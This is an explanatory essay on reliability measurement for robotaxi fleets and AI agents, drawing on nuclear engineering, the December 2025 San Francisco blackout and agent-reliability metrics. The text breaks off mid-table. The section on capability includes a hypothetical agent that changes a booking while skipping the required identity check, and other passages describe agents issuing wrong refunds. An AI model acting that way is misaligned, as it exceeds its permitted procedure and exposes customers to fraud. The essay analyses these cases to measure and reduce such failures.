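Testing hazards in pairs is a reasonable place to start. In the early 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failures in medical devices, a web browser and other conventional software. One or two factors were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none required more than six. This pattern is less certain to hold for learned driving software.

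Combinatorial testing also suits hazards less well than it suits software settings. Twenty hazards, each either present or absent, can combine in over a million ways, yet eight tests can cover every pair because each test can include many hazards. If a car crashes in a test with fog, floodwater, a stalled lorry, a loose dog and six other hazards, the engineer learns little about which pair caused the crash, and such a scene may never occur on a real road. Testing each pair with the other hazards absent takes 190 tests, and testing each set of three this way takes 1,140.

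Running each combination once may also miss the failure, because the method suits programs that either always or never fail for a given pair. If a car fails one time in ten when it meets a stalled lorry in the rain, it will probably pass a single run, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. Repeating all nine tests in the table 29 times would take 261 runs, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a track.

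A developer that has labelled its road recordings can also check which combinations they contain. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce the labels without marking every scene by hand. It uses a list of 95 types of conflict from a large US study of human drivers, such as losing traction or turning across another vehicle's path. People label some ten-second scenes, a vision-language model learns from them to label more, and a smaller model learns to predict the labels from data that the car's software has already computed. Yildiz and colleagues use the labels to find types of conflict that are missing or rare. Because one scene can have several labels, a developer could also count how many of the 4,465 possible pairs its recordings include. However, the smaller model can repeat the larger model's mistakes, and it would have few examples of rare pairs to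 learn from.

For the Cruise crash, a pairwise test plan would have needed factors for the victim's position, the car's lane and the map's accuracy. It would then have included a person lying low in front of a car in an inner lane, and a person lying low where the map was wrong. Working out which tests cover every pair is easy compared with thinking to include map errors in tests of what the car does after a collision.

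### What nuclear engineering can lend

The nuclear industry has a longer history of assessing combined hazards, and the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station shows why this is necessary. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the station's grid supply. Diesel generators started as intended, but less than an hour later the tsunami from the same earthquake flooded the plant and disabled most of them. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The generators could protect the plant against a loss of grid power only if the event that cut the power did not also flood them.

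Nuclear assessors distinguish three types of hazard combination: consequential, where one hazard causes another; correlated, where the hazards share an origin; and unrelated. They list the external hazards for a site, which can number in the dozens, and use a matrix to check whether each hazard could cause or accompany each of the others. They exclude pairs that are physically impossible or far too rare to matter, then analyse the rest. A robotaxi developer could do this for each city. The matrix would not find every combination, but it would prompt the developer to check whether rain and stalled vehicles are independent.

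Nuclear engineers also calculate separately for each level of severity. For earthquakes, they estimate how often the ground shakes at each strength and how likely each part is to fail at that strength, and add up the results. The same method works for storms and roads. Suppose a city has 95 mild storms and 5 severe ones a year. On a given route, a mild storm has a 1 per cent chance of flooding the underpass and a 1 per cent chance of cutting power to the traffic lights. In a severe storm, each chance is 50 per cent. If the two outcomes are independent within storms of the same severity, the expected number of storms a year that cause both is

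95 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.26.

Each outcome has an average probability of 3.45 per cent across all 100 storms. Multiplying these averages would predict both outcomes in 0.12 storms a year, about a tenth of the correct figure. Car developers could measure a similar curve for perception by recording how often a detector misses a stalled lorry at each intensity of rain.

A third tool, the event tree, suits chains of events like the Cruise crash. It starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another vehicle throws a person into a robotaxi's path once in 5 million miles. The robotaxi hits the person in 90 per cent of these cases, misclassifies the impact in half of those collisions, and lacks an acceptable stopping place in a fifth of the misclassified cases. It would then drag someone once in about 56 million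 miles. If it also had to wait for remote confirmation, and that safeguard failed one time in 100, the interval would rise to about 5.6 billion miles.

Each probability in the tree has to apply to cases that have already reached that branch. The chance of misreading an ordinary collision might be one in 1,000, but the probability in the tree is for a person who is already on the ground and mostly hidden from the lidar. Using the ordinary figure would make the estimated interval between draggings 500 times too long.

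Parts of the nuclear method depend on conditions that road fleets lack. A reactor has a few basic safety functions, such as cooling the fuel, so assessors can trace every combination of hazards to its effect on those functions. It also stays in one place, so they can study the coastline, geological faults and flood records for years. Many road hazards are other people, who react to the car and to each other within seconds, and how often their mistakes coincide differs between cities. But a fleet meets far more combinations of hazards in a week than a reactor does in its lifetime, so its developer can check many of the assumed probabilities against what its cars record.

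## Failures with a shared cause, in one vehicle and across a fleet

A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts, or several whole systems, from one shared cause. For example, a backup sensor is much less useful if the same rainstorm blinds both it and the main sensor. For a robotaxi company, the systems that fail together can be hundreds of cars in one city.

### Two sensors and the beta factor

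Suppose either of two sensors can detect a stalled lorry, and each misses it on one demand in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the lorry on one demand in 100 million. If 5 per cent of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, they miss it together on about 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 of demands, or one in 200,000. The pair still misses the lorry 20 times less often than one sensor would, but 500 times more often than if the misses were independent.

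This is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry developed in the 1970s. If p is the chance that one part fails and β is the share of its failures that come from a shared cause, the chance that both parts fail is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Here the second term makes up less than 0.2 per cent of the total. A third identical sensor would shrink only that term, so all three would still fail together about once in 200,000 demands. To lower that rate, engineers have to reduce β, for example by choosing sensors that work on different principles, or make the shared cause rarer. They seldom have records of enough double failures to measure β, but IEC 61508 lets them estimate it from a checklist of how well the parts are separated and how much their designs differ. The result is usually between about 1 and 10 per cent.

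A single β can hide large differences between conditions. Heavy rain blurs a camera's view and also scatters a lidar's laser pulses. Suppose it is raining hard on 1 per cent of demands, and each sensor misses one lorry in 100 in that rain but none in dry weather. Each sensor's overall figure is still one in 10,000. Even if the misses are independent within the rain, both sensors miss on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in a million. That gives a β of only 1 per cent over the year, but in the rain the pair misses lorries 100 times as often as its yearly average.

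Training data can be a shared cause too. If the camera's network and the lidar's network were both trained on drives with no overturned lorries, both may fail to recognise one, even though the sensors use different hardware. Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

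### When many cars fail at once

Cars that run the same software share its faults, but they do not necessarily fail at the same time. Waymo's flood defect was in all 3,791 recalled vehicles, yet the cars drove into water one at a time because each had to encounter a flood first. Many cars fail at once when an event such as a blackout, a faulty software update or a storm like the one that flooded San Francisco's streets in November triggers the same weakness in all of them.

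The trigger can also be inside the company. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A later commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped in place to minimise risk. If that is right, the designers chose a response that is tolerable for one car but becomes dangerous when a hundred cars do it on the same roads.

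A failure rate per vehicle does not show whether failures happen separately or together. If a fleet of 1,000 cars has 1,000 stoppages in a year, the rate is one per car per year, even if all the stoppages happen in one evening. The expected number of failures in the fleet is the sum of the expected numbers for each car, whether or not the failures are dependent. But the timing matters, because a fire engine can usually get around one stopped car, while if hundreds stop at once, the detour may be blocked as well.

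Suppose the beta factor for this fleet is 0.05, meaning that 5 per cent of each car's stoppages come from an event that stops every car in the city. Each car then has 0.05 such stoppages a year, so the event happens on average once every 20 years. A company that has operated there for two years has a 90 per cent chance of never having seen it.

A larger fleet collects miles faster but does not encounter more citywide blackouts, so adding cars in a city does not help show how rare they are. By the 3/n rule, a company needs 30 years without such an event in one city, or three years in each of ten cities, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it happens less than once every ten years per city. The ten cities count separately only if no single cause, such as a bad update, can affect them all. Doubling the fleet also doubles the number of cars that stop when the event occurs.

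### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Fortune reported that a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

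The timeline below draws on filings to the California Public Utilities Commission by Waymo (2026) and the city (SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026), and on text messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signal outages appear |
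| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to their depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
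| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations are clear |

At a meeting on 9 January, Waymo refused to tell regulators how many of its cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. The 829 cars averaged about two stops each, and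 SFCTA confuses stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

Waymo says the count includes some stops caused by congestion and other drivers rather than by dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made at most about one long stop for every four signals they crossed. That would be a very poor record on an ordinary day, but nobody outside the company can work out the true proportion.

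The city's records are independent of Waymo's but incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymos blocked public transit vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

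These are the only public figures on waiting times. San Francisco cannot tell how long the 1,593 stops lasted, because Waymo claims that the detailed reports it sends to the state are confidential. At a city hearing in March, the company again declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Accounts differ on whether the cars lost their mobile connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks and that outside experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states the loss of contact as fact. Waymo's filing doesn't mention it and attributes the problem to the number of requests. A car without a connection could not have sent a request, so lost coverage cannot explain the surge in requests, though it could have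 stranded some cars or slowed the replies. Waymo has not published the connection records that would settle this.

### How a backlog grows

A service that works well on ordinary days can be overwhelmed within half an hour. Suppose assistants can clear 10 requests a minute. At 9 requests a minute they keep up, with short waits when several arrive together. If a blackout raises the rate to 30, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. The newest request must wait an hour, because the assistants need that long to clear the 600 ahead of it.

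If a requests arrive each minute and the assistants clear s, a car that joins t minutes after the surge began waits

(a − s)t / s

minutes. In this example, every minute of the surge adds two minutes to the wait. The queue also outlasts its cause. If requests fall back to 9 a minute after half an hour, the assistants gain on the queue by only one a minute and need ten hours to empty it.

Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages. In a queue like this one, that success is no evidence that the procedure would work in a larger outage, because there is hardly any wait until requests exceed capacity. The company's later changes therefore target the right quantity, the rate of requests. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the example, cutting requests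 from 30 to 9 a minute prevents the backlog, while doubling the number of assistants still leaves 300 cars waiting after half an hour.

Waymo introduced the checks to stop a car from entering an intersection when it should not. Requesting fewer checks reduces needless waiting but could make a wrong crossing more likely, much as adding a second relief valve makes one kind of failure less likely and another more likely. Waymo has not published error rates with and without the checks.

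The number of requests may not be the whole explanation. Waymo told the March hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to assist its worldwide fleet. Spread over the six hours before Waymo suspended service, 7,000 crossings come to about 20 a minute. If every crossing had needed a confirmation and all 70 assistants had been free to help, they could have spent three and a half minutes on each. The requests must have been bunched together or unusually slow to resolve, or the assistants must have had many other requests to handle.

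The assistants may also have been badly allocated. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests for help, and that these could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so some had to move before others could. If 30 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking intersections, assistants can free those 30 in three minutes by helping them first, but if they help cars in order of arrival, some of the 30 could wait an hour. Waymo has since told the city that it has created a kind of triage.

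### Whether remote assistants are part of the system

If a car will not move until an assistant replies, then the assistant, the phone network and the queue are in series with the software. This is true even though a company could argue that its assistants only give advice, since they do not steer and the car decides what to do with the answer.

Suppose a car needs help at one dark signal in ten, and assistants normally answer within two minutes 99.9 per cent of the time. The car then normally makes a long stop at one dark signal in 10,000. If a surge in requests means that only half are answered in time, it makes a long stop at one in 20, so the service is 500 times less reliable even though the software hasn't changed.

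The case for including the assistants is therefore strong, and it also applies to crash statistics. People were available to answer questions during Waymo's driverless miles, so its injury record reflects the cars and assistants together, mostly under normal demand.

Under the industry's levels of automation, a level 4 car is supposed to reach a reasonably safe state without a person's help. Smith also says that level 3 is arguably the better classification for a car that instead pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. That label would be awkward for a car without a driver, because level 3 relies on a person to take over.

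Koopman calls assistants safety-critical and sets four conditions for relying on them. The car has to detect when it needs help, which an over-confident network may fail to do. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request. The assistant also needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. The company must keep assistants' mistakes rare through training and monitoring, because the car often cannot detect them. For example, if the car requests confirmation that a light is green and the assistant wrongly gives it, the car may drive through a red light.

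On 20 December many cars met the first condition because they asked for help, but the third was not met because help came too late. Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

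Waymo describes the blackout as a novel challenge, and told the state that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios it was not even an edge case, because California loses power all the time. The city's evidence also counts against Waymo's description. The scale in December was new, but the hotline was already short of people to answer calls on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text.

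Koopman's diagnosis is mostly right, but it understates the software's role. Waymo's engineers chose to make a car wait at the intersection for an answer, and a car that pulled over after a minute without one would have done less harm in the same queue. The managers kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged.

Fixing the response to dark signals would not protect a fleet from other shared causes of failure. In a holiday traffic jam in July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of battery and blocked San Francisco's streets for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

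### Measures for a whole fleet

The largest number of cars disabled at once and the time taken to clear them would both register such events. The table gives these two measures for the fleet of 1,000 cars, assuming that an isolated stoppage lasts ten minutes and that assistants clear ten cars a minute when the whole fleet stops at once.

| Measure | 1,000 stoppages spread over a year | 1,000 in one evening |
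|---|---|---|
| Stoppages per car per year | 1 | 1 |
| Largest number of cars stopped at once | Probably 2 | 1,000 |
| Time to clear them | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total time stopped | 167 car-hours | About 830 car-hours |

A company could also report the longest waits for remote help, and compare how many requests its staff can handle per minute with the most it expects to receive. That comparison is useful because anyone can check it before a disaster. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

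Regulators have come close to these measures but have not adopted them. According to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), operators did not disclose how many times driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly, so in 2023 the city did not know the number. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires operators to report the start time, end time and location of every stoppage of at least two minutes during passenger service. The commission's staff could calculate the largest number of cars stopped at once by counting overlapping stoppages, but the decision's list of stoppage measures does not include that number.

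The commission requires the monthly average and median length of stoppages for the fleet as a whole, but these can hide an evening of unusually long stoppages. If a fleet has 10,000 ordinary stoppages averaging one minute in a month, plus 1,000 in one evening averaging 50 minutes, the monthly average rises only to about five and a half minutes, and the median hardly changes.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a narrower count in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report a car that stops in an active lane only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. This rule would have excluded more than 96 per cent of the long stops on 20 December. Companies must also state in their reports whether several cars were immobilised at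 once. But the code for this on the California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* covers only cars of the same make that block a lane within 50 metres of each other, so it would not apply to a hundred cars each stranded at a different intersection.

No operator appears to publish either measure routinely. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Cummings want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, so that their operators must show they can handle a large-scale failure. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that scale with the fleet and for exercises to test them. Such an exercise could measure how long it takes to clear a few hundred cars before another blackout happens.

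California's new rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. During the blackout, the dispatchers' 31 calls lasted an average of five minutes each, and they spent most of that time on hold.

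## Measures beyond the failure rate

Two systems can fail equally often but differ greatly in how much harm each failure does, whether anyone gets a warning, and how long the failure takes to fix. In a hypothetical example, an airline is choosing between two AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) to handle booking changes and refunds, and both fail on 1 per cent of requests.

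| Per 10,000 requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Usual failure | Leaves the booking unchanged | Refunds the wrong amount |
| Failures it flags to staff | 90 | 10 |
| Cost of each flagged failure | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of each unflagged failure | $50 | $400 |
| Total cost of failures | $1,400 | $36,100 |

Agent B's failures cost 26 times as much. The airline would also want to know whether an agent fails on the same kinds of request every time, because staff could then handle those requests and leave the rest to the agent.

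### Twelve metrics for AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics for differences like these. They group the metrics under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns they found repeatedly in the standards for aircraft, reactors, cars and railways. They keep the classical definition of reliability as a long-term goal but argue that nobody can yet apply it to agents. People disagree about whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route, and a program that may meet any website or instruction has no fixed operational profile.

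Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they varied the wording, data formats and behaviour of the tools.

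Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. A success rate of 0.5 scores 0, the lowest possible, while 0.9 scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails.

Two agents with 90 per cent accuracy can therefore have different consistency scores. If one always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 90 per cent chance of solving each task, its consistency is 0.64, and its chance of five successes in a row on a given task is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The airline could work around the first agent's weakness but would have to check everything the second agent did.

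The score has two defects. With only five attempts, an agent whose true success rate is 0.5 will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so it scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The more serious defect is that the score can penalize improvement. If a new model raises the success rate on a hard task from 0 to 0.5, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the new model. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that this is because large models have more ways of approaching a task. Part of the explanation may also be that the score falls as the success rate rises from 0 to 0.5.

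Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe outcome consistency as low for all the models. Their post *New Paper*, about an earlier version of the study that covered 14 models, gives a range of 30 to 75 per cent, but they have since corrected a mistake in how they stated the calculation.

Other consistency metrics compare an agent's actions and use of resources across runs. An agent might look up a booking, change it and email the customer on one run, but send the email before making the change on the next. These runs score 1 for their mix of actions, which is the same, but only 0.33 for the order, because two of the three positions differ. The models repeated the mix much more consistently than the order. Resource consistency falls as cost and running time vary more. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

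Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but several did much worse when the instructions had typos or casual wording, especially on the GAIA benchmark.

The good scores for tool faults are weaker evidence than they seem because few faults reach the agent. The test software injects a fault into 20 per cent of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2 per cent, of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of encountering a fault.

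To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. An agent that always reports 90 per cent and succeeds 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers give no clue about which tasks to check. A second metric, discrimination, measures whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. The Brier score combines both properties and is

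1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 90 per cent scores 0.91. If it reported 95 per cent on its successes and 30 per cent on its failures, it would score 0.99.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some recent models. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers worked no better for most models than setting aside answers at random, so Agent A, which flags 90 of its 100 failures, would be exceptional.

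### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

This comparison depends on how the score was built. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise, and consistency can fall when an agent starts to solve harder tasks. The scales are also hard to compare, since a rise in reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the gap to a perfect score, as does a rise in accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, objects that equal weights are a poor fit for some uses and that correlated metrics may count the same property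 twice.

The separate results are more convincing than the average. An agent that solves a task one day and fails it the next is a problem for anyone who wants to leave it unattended, however much weight the average gives to consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend judging the metrics according to how the agent will be used, because a brainstorming tool that produced identical ideas every time would be consistent but nearly useless.

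### Weighting failures by severity

For safety, another language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and looked for violations of set rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding too much. It also judged how severe the errors were. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Recent models had far fewer violations than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

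If 1 per cent of an agent's tasks involve a high-severity violation, its score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If 4 per cent of another agent's tasks involve a low-severity violation, its score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. Over 10,000 tasks, the first agent might expose 100 customers' private data, and the second might make 400 small mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters. This is sensible, but the example shows that the safety score has the same problem, since it also averages over severity. Its weights also count a high-severity violation four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas the FAA requires a catastrophic condition to be a million times rarer than a minor one. Reporting a separate rate for each severity level would make weights unnecessary.

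However, separate rates need a larger sample. Running each of the 26 τ-bench tasks five times gives 130 runs, and doing the same for GAIA's 165 tasks gives 825. The table shows the chance that a model would have no severe violations, assuming the runs are independent.

| True rate of severe violations | No violations in 130 runs | No violations in 825 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.03% |
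| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 92% |

If an agent completed τ-bench without a severe violation, the 3/n rule for failure-free records would put the upper limit on its rate of severe violations at about 2.3 per cent. The real limit is higher, because five attempts at one task are less informative than attempts at five different tasks. An agent that commits a severe violation in one of every 1,000 requests would probably complete the test without any, but could commit ten a month at an airline that handles 10,000 requests a month.

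The judge can also make mistakes. If GPT-4o wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of clean runs, an agent with no violations would still appear to commit about one over 130 runs. The PREreview reviewer similarly says that the judge must be reliable and that nobody has fully established that it is.

### Whether capability makes the metrics redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't yet rely on better accuracy alone to make agents reliable, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and could safely report complete confidence, but current agents are far from that, and harder benchmarks keep appearing as agents improve. They wrote in their post that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate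 problem, and they doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it.

The objection holds for consistency at a somewhat lower accuracy. An agent with accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², because average consistency across tasks is lowest when every task has the same success rate. At 99 per cent accuracy the minimum is 0.96, which leaves little variation to measure.

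The objection fails for safety even when accuracy is perfect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The task counts as a success, but someone who guessed a reference number could change the booking the same way. Rabanser and colleagues concede too much when they call the objection correct in the limit, because this agent would get a perfect score on a benchmark that checks only the final result.

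### How the required success rate changes the answer

Another common measure of AI agents, the time horizon, depends heavily on the success rate a user needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model can be expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human expert's time.

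In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at at least 16 hours. Its horizon at 80 per cent success was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore cuts the task length by a factor of about five.

Most businesses would want a higher rate than 80 per cent. If the fitted curve continued in the same shape, the chance of success on a task of t hours would be

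1 / (1 + (t/16)ᵏ),

and the three-hour figure gives k ≈ 0.83. The last three rows below are extrapolations from this formula.

| Success rate required | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | About 70 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 14 seconds |

The direction of this trend is certain, but the last rows could be wrong by a large factor. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, so the first row is only a lower bound. The curve's shape is also doubtful for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in the required success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

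A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of three hours might always solve four-fifths of three-hour tasks and always fail the rest, or it might solve each of them four times in five. Measuring outcome consistency, which is whether repeated attempts at the same task give the same result, would distinguish the two cases.

METR has since changed its tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update covering public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

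Benchmarks may also overstate success rates on ordinary work, because automatic scoring favours tasks with a clear right answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on OpenAI's internal work, the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. A horizon measured on one mix of tasks may not apply to another with a different operational profile, even if both take people equally long.

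### Resilience

A success rate also doesn't measure how well a system keeps working after a failure, which many systems have to do. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) discusses ships without crews, which may be days from anyone who could repair them. It distinguishes a disturbance, such as debris striking a propeller, from a disruption, the loss of capability that may follow. Disturbances will always happen, but a well-designed ship can prevent some disruptions and limit the others.

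Gorman and Payne measure prevention by how much less often a given disruption occurs. They measure the response by how far capability falls, and recovery by how quickly and fully it returns.

Suppose two ships each hit debris once in 1,000 hours. Ship A drops to 20 per cent of full speed and regains 8 percentage points an hour, so it recovers in 10 hours. Ship B drops only to 60 per cent but regains 1 point an hour, so it needs 40 hours. Because speed returns at a constant rate, the lost capability is half the initial drop times the recovery time. Ship A loses ½ × 0.8 × 10, or 4 hours of full-speed travel, and ship B loses ½ × 0.4 × 40, or 8 hours.

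Ship A therefore loses less time, but a captain might still prefer ship B. If a ship needs half its full speed to hold its course in a storm, ship A would be unable to do so for nearly four hours, while ship B always could. How much speed a ship recovers can matter more than either figure. If ship A recovered to only 90 per cent of full speed for the remaining 190 hours of a voyage, it would lose another 19 hours of full-speed travel.

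Engineers usually calculate a system's reliability with a fault tree, but Gorman and Payne consider this inadequate for autonomous systems with rare, multi-hazard failures. An ordinary fault tree describes a single moment and leaves out what the system does next. It also treats the probability and severity of a failure as separate quantities, although detecting a leak early on a ship changes both. Gorman and Payne suggest models that track the ship's condition over time, including fault trees with time limits for reaction and recovery.

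Their article proposes an approach but reports no measurements from a real ship. Its measures require a list of disturbances to test against, so unlisted events remain a difficulty. The measures are still useful for agents and robotaxis. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score shows how far accuracy falls when a tool breaks, but not how long the agent takes to recover. In San Francisco's blackout, much of the harm came from the time it took to clear the stopped cars.

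### Whether fewer deaths overall is enough

Net risk, the total harm from driverless cars compared with the harm from human drivers, dominates public debate about the cars' safety. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a good net figure is necessary but not enough. They propose redefining safety as a set of constraints and accordingly set six criteria.

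| Criterion | Something it would rule out |
|---|---|
| No more total harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions | Comparing a new car on dry city streets with an average old car in all weathers |
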